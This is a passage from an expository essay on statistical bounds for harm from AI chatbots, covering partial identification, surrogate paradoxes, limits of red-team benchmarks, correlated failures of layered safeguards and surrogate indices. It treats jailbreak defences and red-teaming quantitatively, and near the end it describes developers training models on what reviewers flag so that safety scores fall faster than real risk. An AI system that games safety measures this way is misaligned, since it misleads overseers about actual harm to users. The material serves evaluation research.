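| 8 | 8% | 8% | 8.0% |
| 40 | 40% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| 80 | 80% | 0% | 4.0% |

Harm under B is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Since harm under A was 8%, the company cannot tell whether B's better score comes with less harm or more. Halving the flags would halve the harm only in the last row, where everyone who was harmed had a flag.

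The turning point is an overlap of 8 people, which is what we would expect if flags and harm were unrelated (8% of the 100 flagged users). Above that, B reduces harm.

The harm rate could fall by as much as 4 percentage points but rise by less than half a point. B moves 50 people per 1,000 from the flagged group to the group that passed, where their harm rate can't exceed 8.9% if the rates carry over. As long as that assumption holds, a model with fewer flags can't do much more harm than its predecessor.

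The company might also assume that flagged users come to harm at least as often as others. That narrows the range to 4.0% to 8.0%, which rules out an increase but still allows no change. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) studies such assumptions, which fix the direction of an association but not its strength. The assumption is reasonable for most safety tests, but it could fail if a flag prompts staff to contact the user and offer help, because flagged users may then end up better off than people whose troubles nobody noticed.

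Nobody has used B for a year, so unless the company assumes that A's harm rates carry over to B, the harm rate among B's users, flagged or not, could be anything from 0 to 100%. A harmful side effect of B could make that assumption false, and so could a common cause of good scores and low harm. Even a complete record of which A users were in both groups would not solve this problem.

### When average harm is known but its victims are not

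Suppose the company runs a year-long trial, assigning people to A or B at random, and finds that 8% of A's users and 6% of B's come to harm. Apart from sampling error, it knows that B lowers average harm by 2 percentage points relative to A. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds don't make this result less certain, because an average effect depends only on the two marginal distributions.

They do limit what the trial can show about individuals. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, defines the fraction negatively affected as the share of people who would have a good outcome under the old option and a bad one under the new. Here it is the share who would have been fine with A but come to harm with B. Kallus applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds by treating harm under A and harm under B as the two separately measured quantities. Writing h_A and h_B for the two harm rates:

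max(0, h_B − h_A) ≤ share newly harmed ≤ min(h_B, 1 − h_A)

With rates of 8% and 6%, B may have newly harmed nobody, or as many as 6% of users.

| | Fewest newly harmed | Most newly harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm under both models | 6% | 0% |
| Harm under A only | 2% | 8% |
| Harm under B only | 0% | 6% |
| Harm under neither | 92% | 86% |

Both columns fit the trial exactly. In the first, B spares a quarter of the people A would have harmed. In the second, B spares all of them but harms a different group nearly as large. A larger trial would not show which column is correct. Kallus proves that, in general, researchers can determine the exact share from data only if they can sort people into groups in which the outcome under at least one of the two options is certain.

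A regulator who cares only about total harm can ignore the difference, because the total is the same in both columns. But the second column is much worse in the eyes of anyone who thinks a company has a special duty not to injure people who were doing fine. Kallus mentions fairness to individuals and effects on a company's reputation as reasons to want to know the difference.

Reporting average effects for separate groups does not answer the question either. In *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) imagine a drug given to two groups of patients. It saves 80% of the first group and kills the other 20%, while in the second group it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is 60 percentage points in both groups, but most doctors would hesitate to give the drug to the first group.

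### Harm measured on a scale

Loneliness, dependence and financial loss come in degrees, so a yes/no record loses information. For such outcomes, researchers use the Makarov bounds, which give the smallest and largest possible share of people who would be worse off under B when the company knows only how severity is distributed under each model.

Suppose a survey measures users' loneliness after a year on a scale from 0 to 100. With A, 70% of users score 30 or below, but with B only 60% do. At least 10% of users would then score 30 or below with A and above 30 with B, so B makes at least 10% of users lonelier than A would. Suppose also that 90% of users score 60 or below with A, compared with 95% with B. By the same argument, B makes at least 5% of users less lonely than A would, so it makes at most 95% lonelier.

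The Makarov bounds use the largest gap in each direction, over every level of severity t. In the form given by Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, adapted to harm, they are

max [F_A(t) − F_B(t)] ≤ P(H_B > H_A) ≤ 1 − max [F_B(t) − F_A(t)]

where F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of users at severity t or below, and a negative maximum counts as zero. If the gaps of 10 and 5 points are the largest, B makes between 10% and 95% of users lonelier. That range is very wide, but its lower end is informative. B could reduce average loneliness by helping the loneliest users, and the company would still know that it had made at least one user in ten worse off.

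Andrey Kolmogorov had asked the more general question of how the sum of two quantities can be distributed when only their separate distributions are known. Makarov and Rüschendorf answered it independently in 1982. Many later papers on treatment effects use a version for differences, but Zhang and Richardson found that it mishandles ties, which makes the bounds needlessly wide when outcomes take only a few values. In the trial with harm rates of 8% and 6%, the older formula gives an upper bound of 98% on the share of users newly harmed by B. The corrected formula gives 6%, matching the two-by-two table.

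*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) applies such bounds to a real intervention, putting a lower bound on the share of borrowers whose costs would fall if pawnshops required structured repayments. The paper then assumes rank invariance, meaning that each borrower would have the same place in the ranking of outcomes with or without the requirement. This is perfect positive dependence between the two potential outcomes, and it narrows the range to a single estimate that about 90% of borrowers would benefit.

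*Partial Identification of Distributional Treatment Effects in Panel Data* (Madigasekara, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes rank invariance as a very strong assumption. It would mean that the person who would be loneliest using chatbot A would also be loneliest using chatbot B. That seems unlikely if B appeals to a different kind of user.

### The individual surrogate paradox

B can harm some people even if it worsens nobody's score and a better score harms nobody. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* constructs an example in which the surrogate and the outcome each have two possible values. The treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. On average, the treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points, but 23.5% of people have a bad outcome and would have had a good one without the treatment.

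The paper suggests that the drug warfarin may work this way. It prevents strokes in people with a common heart rhythm disorder, and preventing strokes is good for survival. But it can also cause major bleeding, so it may kill some of the people whose stroke risk it lowered.

The formal definition allows for exceptions. Suppose the treatment worsens the surrogate for at most a share c₁ of people, and improving the surrogate worsens the outcome for at most a share c₂. The individual surrogate paradox occurs if the treatment worsens the outcome for more than a share c₁ + c₂ of people.

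VanderWeele's three conditions, which rule out the paradox for averages, all hold in the paper's example. The chance of a good outcome is 50% for people with the worse surrogate value and 75% for people with the better one, whichever treatment they had, and the treatment never worsens the surrogate. A company could confirm all this in a perfect trial and still not know that the treatment had made outcomes worse for nearly a quarter of people.

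Of the criteria the paper examines, only a strong surrogate with just two values rules out the individual paradox without further assumptions. When a surrogate is strong, the treatment affects the outcome only through it, so the treatment can worsen someone's outcome only by changing their surrogate. Either the surrogate got worse, and the person counts towards c₁, or it got better and this harmed them, and they count towards c₂. This argument fails when the surrogate has three or more values. A safety flag has two values, but it is hard to believe that a chatbot could affect people's lives only through whether a reviewer would flag their conversation.

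Yan and colleagues study harm along separate routes and find that a route can harm users who are no worse off overall. For example, B could affect users directly, through its replies, and indirectly, by changing how much time they spend with it. For half of users, the new replies do harm, but the change in time spent makes up for it. For the other half, the replies help, but the change in time spent cancels the benefit. Each route alone harms half of all users, yet nobody ends up worse off.

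A developer would want to know this because it might be able to keep the good replies and discourage the extra hours. But measuring the direct harm would require observing people who receive B's replies while spending as much time as they would have spent with A. A trial that only compares A with B can't do that, so Yan and colleagues apply the Makarov bounds to each route as well.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

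Madigasekara and colleagues write that bounds based only on marginal distributions are likely to be wide and uninformative. Wu and colleagues add that the extremes can be reached only under unusual conditions. For example, B can have newly harmed 6% of users only if nobody would come to harm under both models. That is hard to believe, since some people's troubles would surely get worse with either chatbot.

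This is a fair criticism of the worst case as a forecast. But when harm is rare, the worst case is less extreme than it sounds. If harm under A and harm under B were independent, B would newly harm 92% × 6% ≈ 5.5% of users, close to the maximum of 6%.

There is also a reason not to replace a wide range with a convenient assumption. Ji, Lei and Spector (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects*, quote a principle of the economist Charles Manski: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." A company that reports harm under B as 6.2%, when its evidence supports anything from 4.0% to 8.4%, has made up the difference. It would do better to look for more information. (Researchers can also restrict how strongly two outcomes depend on each other, which requires a judgement about what is plausible.)

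The company can calculate the bounds within groups of similar users and then add up the results. Sun and Zhang (2026) prove in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* that this never widens the range for the overlap. The range does not always narrow when the groups differ, so their claim that it does is too optimistic. Suppose a fifth of A's users have a flag rate of 30% and a harm rate of 28%, while the rest have rates of 5% and 3%. The range for the share of users both flagged and harmed is 0 to 8%, with or without the grouping.

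The lower bound rises only if flags and harm are so common in some group that they must overlap. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users start using the chatbot during a personal crisis.

| | Users | Flagged | Harmed | Both flagged and harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a crisis | 100 | 60 | 60 | 20 to 60 |
| Others | 900 | 40 | 20 | 0 to 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 to 80 |

At least 20 people are now in both groups. If the overall harm rates for flagged and unflagged users also hold under B, harm under B is between 4.0% and 7.3%, so B does less harm than A.

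But the crisis may cause both the flags and the harm. If so, the company should instead carry over the harm rates among flagged and passed users within each group. Suppose B halves the flags in both groups. If only 20 of the users in a crisis were both flagged and harmed, then all 40 who passed were harmed, a higher rate than among those flagged. B lets 70 of the users in a crisis pass, so 80 would be harmed instead of 60. Across all users, the range for harm under B becomes 4% to 10%. The extra information narrowed the range of possible overlap between flags and harm, but the conclusion about B depends even more on which rates the company thinks will stay the same.

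Once a trial has measured harm under both models, dividing users into groups is more useful for detecting new harm from B. If the harm rate rises from 20% to 30% in a group containing a tenth of users, B has newly harmed at least 1% of all users, even if average harm fell. Grouping usually won't lower the upper bound on the share newly harmed, because that requires a group in which the two harm rates add up to more than 100%.

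When researchers group people by many characteristics, each group may be too small to estimate the rates directly, so they use a statistical model. For randomized experiments, Ji and colleagues developed a method whose bounds remain valid even if the model is badly wrong, though the bounds may then be wider than necessary.

Ecological inference also offers some evidence on how well narrowing the bounds works in practice. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* combined the Duncan–Davis limits with a model of how rates vary from place to place, and tested this on hundreds of real tables whose true answers were known. For most of the tables that passed an initial check, the new ranges were on average much shorter and still contained the true answer. The remaining cases show that the model can exclude the true answer, which the original limits never do.

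Linking even a minority of records can help a great deal. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 users of A let the company match their conversations to their survey answers. Of these, 30 had a flag, 24 came to harm, and 12 were in both groups. The volunteers are clearly not typical, since their flag rate is 15% and the overall rate is 10%, so we should not assume that the other 800 show the same pattern.

No such assumption is necessary. By subtraction, 70 of the other 800 users had a flag and 56 came to harm, so between 0 and 56 of them had a flag and also came to harm. Adding the 12 volunteers who did gives an overall range of 12 to 68. If A's overall harm rates carry over, harm under B is between 4.7% and 7.8%, and the company can conclude that B does less harm. Nine linked cases would have been enough, because the turning point is 8.

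*Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (Tabri, 2026) gives formulas for cases like this that hold regardless of who gets recorded or why. The overall totals must describe the same population as the records, and the formulas do not account for sampling error.

Tabri shows that records can narrow the bounds even if nobody appears in them twice. In one invented example, outside data show that half the population would fall below some threshold under each of two treatments. On those figures alone, the share who would be below it under the first treatment and above it under the second could be anything from 0 to 50%. That range narrows if records show that half the population takes each treatment and that 80% of each half falls below the threshold.

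In the population, 40% took the first treatment and fell below, and another 40% took the second treatment and fell below. Only 50% would fall below under the second treatment, so at most 10% of the population took the first but would have fallen below under the second. Therefore, at least 30% of the population fell below under the first treatment and would have been above under the second.

The gain comes from how people ended up with their treatments, and it disappears if assignment is random. A company could use the method by combining harm rates from a randomized trial with records of users who chose their own model.

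**Links at a nearby cut-off.** Old records linking flags to harm remain useful if reviewers change how strict they are. Suppose an earlier, slightly stricter standard flagged 9% of A's users, and the company found that 4% of all A's users were both flagged and harmed. The current standard flags those same people and another 1% of users, so the share both flagged and harmed must now be between 4% and 5%. If the overall rates carry over, harm under B is between 5.7% and 6.2%.

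Lux and Papapantoleon (2016), in *Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance*, give the general formula for bounds when part of the copula is known. They use it to price financial options that depend on several assets and find that partial information about how the assets move together narrows the range of possible prices significantly.

Madigasekara and colleagues use the histories of people who switch in and out of a treatment. They assume that the unknown dependence between a person's outcomes in successive periods matches a dependence that researchers can observe in a similar group. In their example, the effect of exercise on body weight among Australian adults, this assumption gave narrower bounds than methods that don't restrict the dependence. A chatbot company could try the same approach with people who switch between models, if it follows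 them for long enough and has enough users with matching histories.

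## From one session to a year of use, and from one test to several

A short test can estimate the chance that one session harms the user, but people may use a chatbot for hundreds of sessions. Suppose a session with model B has a 0.1% chance of harming the user, and everybody has one session a day for a year. The share of users harmed at least once could be anywhere from 0.1% to 36.5%, depending on how often the same people are harmed repeatedly, which a test of single sessions does not measure.

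### Bounds for at least one harm

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds for two groups extend to any number of events. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the chances of harm in n sessions, then

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(harm in at least one session) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

Anyone harmed on a given day is also harmed during the year, so the share of people harmed over the year is at least as large as the share harmed on any one day. The yearly share is at most the sum of the daily shares, because that sum counts everyone harmed during the year at least once, and counts people harmed on several days more than once.

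If 1,000 users each have one session a day, a harm rate of 0.1% means one harmful session a day, or 365 a year. Those 365 sessions could involve anywhere from one user to 365.

| Pattern of harm | Users who come to harm | Harmful sessions for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| The same user every day | 1 | 365 |
| Sessions independent | about 306 | 1.2 on average |
| A different user every day | 365 | 1 |

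The middle row comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, here 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ = 30.6%. Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, that this formula requires independent exposures, while expected losses add up whether or not the exposures are independent. A company that reports only its rate of harmful sessions would publish the same figure for all three rows.

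The yearly risk is near the lower end when a few vulnerable people have bad sessions almost every day, for example because the chatbot keeps reinforcing a delusion. It is at the upper end when nobody is harmed twice, which could happen if people who lose money on a chatbot's advice stop asking it about money.

Differences between users usually lower the yearly figure. Suppose a tenth of users face a 1% chance of harm in each session and the rest face none, so the average is still 0.1%. Even if each vulnerable user's sessions are independent, the yearly risk across all users is 9.7%, less than a third of the 30.6% in the table, although 97% of the vulnerable users come to harm.

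Following the same users for two days at a time would narrow the range. Suppose half of the people harmed on any day were also harmed the day before. Each new day then adds at most 0.05% of users to the total, so the yearly risk is at most 0.1% + 364 × 0.05% = 18.3%. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves a general version of this bound for systems that work in several steps.

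### Harm that builds up across sessions

These bounds apply only if each session either harms the user or does not. Loneliness and loss of skill rarely fit that description. Every user could be worse off after a year even if no single session did any harm. The rate of harm per session would then be zero, and adding it up over 365 sessions would still give zero. Srivastava treats harm from a system that meets all its requirements as a separate category, which needs its own evidence.

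A company could try to measure the small change from each session. Suppose dependence on a chatbot becomes harmful at 100 points, sessions never lower it, and users start at zero and gain an average of 20 points over the year. That average is the sum of the average daily changes, whether or not a user's changes on different days are correlated, but it doesn't determine what share of users reach 100. The share is zero if everyone gains 20 points, and 20% if a fifth of users gain 100 and the rest gain nothing.

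Even this calculation needs measurements from throughout the year, because a test with new volunteers measures only the effect of a first session. The two-hundredth session may affect the same person quite differently, especially if they have stopped seeing friends by then.

### What a clean test result establishes

Testers also need many trials to show that the risk per session is as low as 0.1%. If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 5%.

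| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation of the upper limit on the true rate. Srivastava's counts assume that the trials are independent and that they come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Because the results are only upper limits, the true rate after 299 clean trials could be 0.9% or zero.

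The result also depends on whether a trial is one session or one person's year of use. After 2,995 clean sessions, the yearly risk could still be as high as 36.5%. To lower that limit to 1% by adding up the risks of single sessions, the company would need about 109,000 clean sessions. It could instead follow 299 users for a year. If none came to harm, their yearly risk would be below 1% with the same confidence, with no assumption about how one person's sessions are related. The number of sessions is almost the same (299 × 365 ≈ 109,000), but the year-long study could also detect harms that build up.

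### Common harms and rare ones

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar calculations to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur argues that the value of safety benchmarks depends on how common the harm is, and disagrees with some critics' conclusion that they are close to worthless.

The argument compares two possibilities, that a model's harm rate has some given value or that it is half as high. A clean result is more likely if the rate is lower, and the ratio of the two probabilities shows how far the result should shift the odds. Take AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests:

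- If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the chance of a clean result is 0.5% or 7.4%. Getting one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14.
- If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the chance is 59% or 77%. A clean result multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds for a given testing budget. To multiply the odds by ten, a clean result needs 458 prompts when the higher rate is 1%, but 46,049 when it is 0.01%. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can afford, then for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000 a clean result cannot even double the odds. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. It can provide good evidence about common harms, but for rare catastrophic ones developers need some other kind of evidence. (The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, since published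 estimates for leading models are sparse.)

Kaur also finds, correctly, that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. In 520 prompts, we expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. Seeing only one therefore also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none. At 0.1%, a single failure favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result. Whatever the rate, a failure that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of the behaviour, and clean results on ordinary prompts do little to show that it isn't.

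Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Getting the same increase from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models therefore isn't enough to make a clean result convincing. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because testers choose each prompt in light of earlier replies.

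Ordinary benchmarks may also fail to meet the two conditions for counting trials. Many prompts are variations on a few templates, so a model that handles one will probably handle the others. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts count as about 150 independent prompts under Kaur's approximation.

The prompts also differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks to 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Unless we assume some link between benchmark results and harm in ordinary use, a clean result puts no upper limit on that harm. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, which Kaur did not include in the comparison.

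### Several tests or safeguards

Developers rarely depend on one test or one safeguard. They might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its replies and monitor its users, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses. Similarly, a dangerous model may pass one test but fail the next. For k safeguards with failure rates f₁, …, f_k, the bounds are

max(0, f₁ + … + f_k − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(f₁, …, f_k)

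max(0, 1 − f₁ − … − f_k) ≤ P(all work) ≤ 1 − max(f₁, …, f_k)

The bounds for "all work" follow from those for "at least one harm", because all the safeguards work exactly when none of them fails.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the chance that every safeguard fails can depend on whether they fail in the same cases. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed in the same cases. Adding a safeguard can't raise the chance that all of them fail, but it may not lower it either.

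Positive dependence can be good or bad, depending on what it takes to cause harm. Li gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time.

| | Independent failures | Failures with a correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one step fails | 9.75% | 8.3% |
| Both steps fail | 0.25% | 1.7% |

The average number of failures is the same in both columns, but correlation concentrates them in fewer cases. This makes harm less likely when any single failure can cause it, as in a year of sessions or a task whose steps must all succeed. But when safeguards back each other up and harm occurs only if they all fail, correlation makes harm more likely, almost seven times so in the example.

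With three or more steps, a positive correlation between every pair does not guarantee this pattern. Li describes three steps that each fail half the time, with each pair failing together 27% of the time (independent steps would do so 25% of the time). The chance of at least one failure could be as low as 73% or as high as 96%, compared with 87.5% if the steps were independent. Even perfect data on every pair would not determine this chance.

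*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a maximum as a minimum for the chance that three safety layers all work. Its formula starts from the "all work" floor and adds back the overlap between each pair of failures, and a theorem in Li's paper implies that the result is a maximum. If all three layers fail on the same 10% of tasks, the formula gives a minimum of 100%, but the true chance that all three work is 90%.

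### How often failures coincide

Experiments suggest that AI components often fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on retail and financial tasks, with one agent passing its work to the other. Fixed code checked whether each agent had followed its rules. When both agents ran on the same model, one failed 39.4% of the 6,000 tasks and the other failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks. Both actually failed on 36.3%, close to the maximum of 37.2% that the bounds allow. This was 90% of the tasks on which at least one agent failed.

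An agent that receives bad work from another is more likely to fail, which could explain part of this result. But the researchers also found strong correlations between agents that never saw each other's work. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap from 90% to 74% or 79%, depending on the model. Using a model from a different company made no further consistent difference.

Another cause is that some cases are difficult for every model. Li tested six models on classifying network traffic and then identifying the type of attack. Failures in the two steps were about as correlated when different models handled them as when one model did both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a similar pattern in seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen measurable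 pairs, mostly because some cases were harder for all the defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) recommends measuring this overlap by running every defence on the same prompts, because that is what happens in real use.

### What joint measurements add

Without joint measurements, the guaranteed minimum chance that all components work is often too low to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of four components that each work on 75% of tasks. If no two components fail on the same task, every task has one failure, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. The actual chance that all four work would be about 32% if they were independent, and could be as high as 75%. For ten components, the minimum is zero unless they work more than 90% of the time on average.

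The researchers then showed how much joint data can help, using four agents that ran on the same model and attempted the same 717 tasks. They used a computer to search all the joint distributions that fit the measurements, within sampling error, and find the one in which all four agents succeeded together least often.

| Success rates used | Guaranteed minimum for all four succeeding |
|---|---|
| Each agent and each pair | 0.2455 |
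| Each agent, each pair and each group of three | 0.4116 |

All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Most of the remaining gap comes from the small number of tasks. If the measured rates were exact, data on single agents and pairs would put that figure between 50.8% and 55.7%, and adding data on groups of three would narrow the range to 52.7–53.4%.

Because all four agents attempted the same tasks, the researchers could also count how often all of them succeeded. Allowing for sampling error, the count gives a minimum of about 50%, which is better than either figure in the table. The search is more useful when a company has tested its components only in smaller groups.

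Filling the gap with a standard statistical model of dependence can fail badly, as Bhardwaj and colleagues show. They simulated three components whose success rates, singly and in pairs, exactly matched such a model. Under the model, the chance that all three work was 39.2%, but the true figure was 33.0%. A lower limit that should have been valid 95% of the time was valid in only 36% of simulations with 250 cases and 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong number. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) reports a milder form of the same problem in an example risk model, where ignoring or simplifying dependence made the range of plausible outcomes too narrow.

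An exact alternative needs no assumption about dependence. Bensalem and colleagues multiply the chance that the first layer works by the chance that the second works when the first has, and by the chance that the third works when the first two have. Similarly, the share of chatbot users who go a year without a harmful session is the product of the daily chances of avoiding one, each measured only among users who have avoided one so far.

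Measuring those probabilities requires following people for the whole year. Bensalem and colleagues note that developers must estimate such probabilities again whenever they update or replace the underlying model.

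## Predicting later outcomes from several early ones: the surrogate index

A company that can't follow B's users for a year can measure several things in the first two weeks, such as flags, hours of use and answers to a questionnaire about loneliness. If it also has year-long records from people who used earlier models, it can learn how such measurements related to later harm and use that relationship to forecast harm under B. This forecast is called a surrogate index. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, the conditions under which it works, and the size of the error when it doesn't.

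### How the method works

The method combines two sets of data. In the new experiment, the company knows which model each person used and their early measurements, but not whether they later came to harm. In the old data, it knows the early measurements of other people and whether they later came to harm, and it does not need to know which model they used.

1. In the old data, fit a formula that predicts harm from the early measurements. Suppose it is 3%, plus 20 percentage points if the user had a flag, plus 2 points for each daily hour of use.
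2. Apply the formula to everyone in the new experiment. Each person's predicted harm is their surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index of B's users with that of A's users.

| | A | B | Change in predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a flag | 10% | 5% | −1.0 point |
| Average daily hours | 1.5 | 2.25 | +1.5 points |
| **Predicted harm** | 8.0% | 8.5% | +0.5 points |

B's lower flag rate predicts less harm, but its users spend more time with it, which went with more harm in the old data. The index uses the old data to weight the two outcomes. Without it, someone would have to judge how many extra hours offset one fewer flag. The formula can be nonlinear and can include facts about people from before the experiment, such as their age.

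### Three assumptions

The difference in the average index equals the effect on average harm if three assumptions hold:

- **Unconfounded treatment.** Nothing that affects the outcomes also affects who gets A or B, once we account for what we know about people beforehand. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people in the new experiment with the same early measurements and background, knowing who used which model would not improve the forecast of harm.
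- **Comparability.** People with the same early measurements and background face the same risks of harm in the old data and in the new experiment. The old data must also include people like everyone in the new experiment.

Surrogacy and comparability let the company fill in each person's missing outcome with the average outcome of similar people in the old data.

The company can check whether the old data cover the same range of people. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications in these data beyond such overlap requirements. To test surrogacy, the company would have to compare harm between users of A and users of B with the same early measurements, but neither dataset records both the model and the harm for the same person. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) warns that treatments commonly affect outcomes through channels that bypass the surrogate,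 which is one way surrogacy can fail.

Surrogacy can also fail when something else affects both the early measurements and harm, even if B affects harm only through those measurements. A's and B's users with the same measurements may then be different kinds of people, as with the cautious and careless users earlier. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of a streaming service, where a subscriber's free time affects both how much they watch now and whether they keep subscribing.

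Poor coverage is a particular problem for forecasts about small groups. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* that estimates become unstable when some kinds of people rarely appear in the long-run data. The most vulnerable chatbot users may well be such a group if they tend to drop out of year-long studies.

### Why several early measurements beat one

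Athey and colleagues use advertising to show the danger of relying on a single measurement. Suppose a company wants to predict purchases from clicks, and its old data come from informative advertisements. People who clicked on those were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. The company then tests a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. An index that uses only clicks will overestimate how many purchases the new advertisement produces.

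Adding the time people spend on the website should reduce the error, because people who clicked out of curiosity will probably leave quickly. It may not remove the error completely, since time on the website is also an imperfect sign of interest.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment at Facebook. The company turned off some of its quality filters for a random group of users. The most important were those against clickbait and against pages built to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active.

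Extra measurements also help when a treatment works in several ways. An education programme might raise later wages through mathematics, language and social skills, so a mathematics test alone would miss part of its effect. Even if only one skill matters, a written and an oral exam together measure it better than either does alone.

Athey and colleagues suggest that using several tests can also reduce the problem of "teaching to the test". Safety scores can have this problem because developers may train a model on the kinds of conversation that reviewers flag, and flags would then fall by more than the underlying risk. Measurements that the developers did not train on, such as users' sleep or contact with friends, could reveal the difference. But this protection may not last if the company starts targeting those measurements too. In a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, one participant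 gave the example of a platform that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then raises day 7 activity by sending people a notification every seven days.

### How large the errors can be

Athey and colleagues derive formulas for the error when an assumption fails. To keep them short, suppose the company assigns people at random and uses no background information. Let s be a person's early measurements and E the average over everyone in the new experiment.

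| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Share of people in the experiment who use B |
| p(s) | The same share among people with measurements s |
| h_A(s), h_B(s) | Average harm among A's and B's users with measurements s |
| h_new(s), h_old(s) | Average harm among all people with measurements s, in the new experiment and in the old data |

The error is the true effect minus the index's estimate. If only surrogacy fails, it is

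E[ (h_B(s) − h_A(s)) × p(s)(1 − p(s)) / (p(1 − p)) ]

The first factor is how much more harm B's users suffer than A's users with the same measurements. The second is a weight, which is close to 0 if the model someone used can almost be identified from the measurements, and close to 1 if the measurements barely help to identify it. In the running example, half of the people use B, and reviewers flag 10% of A's users and 5% of B's, so the weight averages 0.99. If B's users suffer 2 percentage points more harm than A's users with the same score, the index misses almost all of that difference.

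If only comparability fails, the error is

E[ (h_new(s) − h_old(s)) × (p(s) − p) / (p(1 − p)) ]

The first factor is how much the link between measurements and harm has changed since the old data. The second factor is zero if B has no effect on the measurements. A change that is the same for everybody cancels out, because it shifts predicted harm equally for both models. With the flag rates above, a 10-point change in the harm rate among flagged users alone shifts the answer by only half a point. Harm that bypasses the flags can therefore cause much more error in a flag-based index than a moderate change in how strongly flags predict harm.

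For a new AI model, the two assumptions are likely to fail together. Suppose the old data come only from users of A, and the link they show still holds for A. If B causes harm that the measurements miss, both assumptions fail for B's users. Together, the two errors make the index miss the whole difference between h_B(s) and h_A(s), averaged over B's users. In the earlier example where B added 0.8 to harm outside the score, the index would predict that harm falls by 0.5, when it actually rises by 0.3.

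### Worst-case bounds

Athey and colleagues prove that if harm has no upper or lower limit and the company drops the assumption of either surrogacy or comparability, it can't rule out any value of the effect, however much data of the same kind it collects. Without surrogacy, for example, the data determine only a weighted average of harm under A and harm under B at each set of measurements. Because harm is unlimited, any difference between the two is consistent with that average.

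The range is finite when harm is a yes/no outcome. Suppose half the people in the experiment use A and half use B, and the old data imply that 7% of all of them will come to harm. Without the surrogacy assumption, 14% of A's users and none of B's could be harmed, or the reverse. The effect of B could therefore be anywhere from −14 to +14 percentage points, though the early measurements may narrow this range a little.

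That calculation still assumes that the old data correctly predict harm for A's and B's users taken together. A company with no long-run data on any model like B has little reason to believe this. If it trusts the old data only for A, harm under B could again be anything from 0 to 100%.

Dropping comparability instead gives a narrower range in the running example. If surrogacy holds, B can affect harm only by changing who gets a flag. It reduces the share of users with a flag by 5 points, so its effect on harm must lie between −5 and +5 points. (Researchers can also cap the size of each violation, which narrows both ranges.)

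### The job-training test

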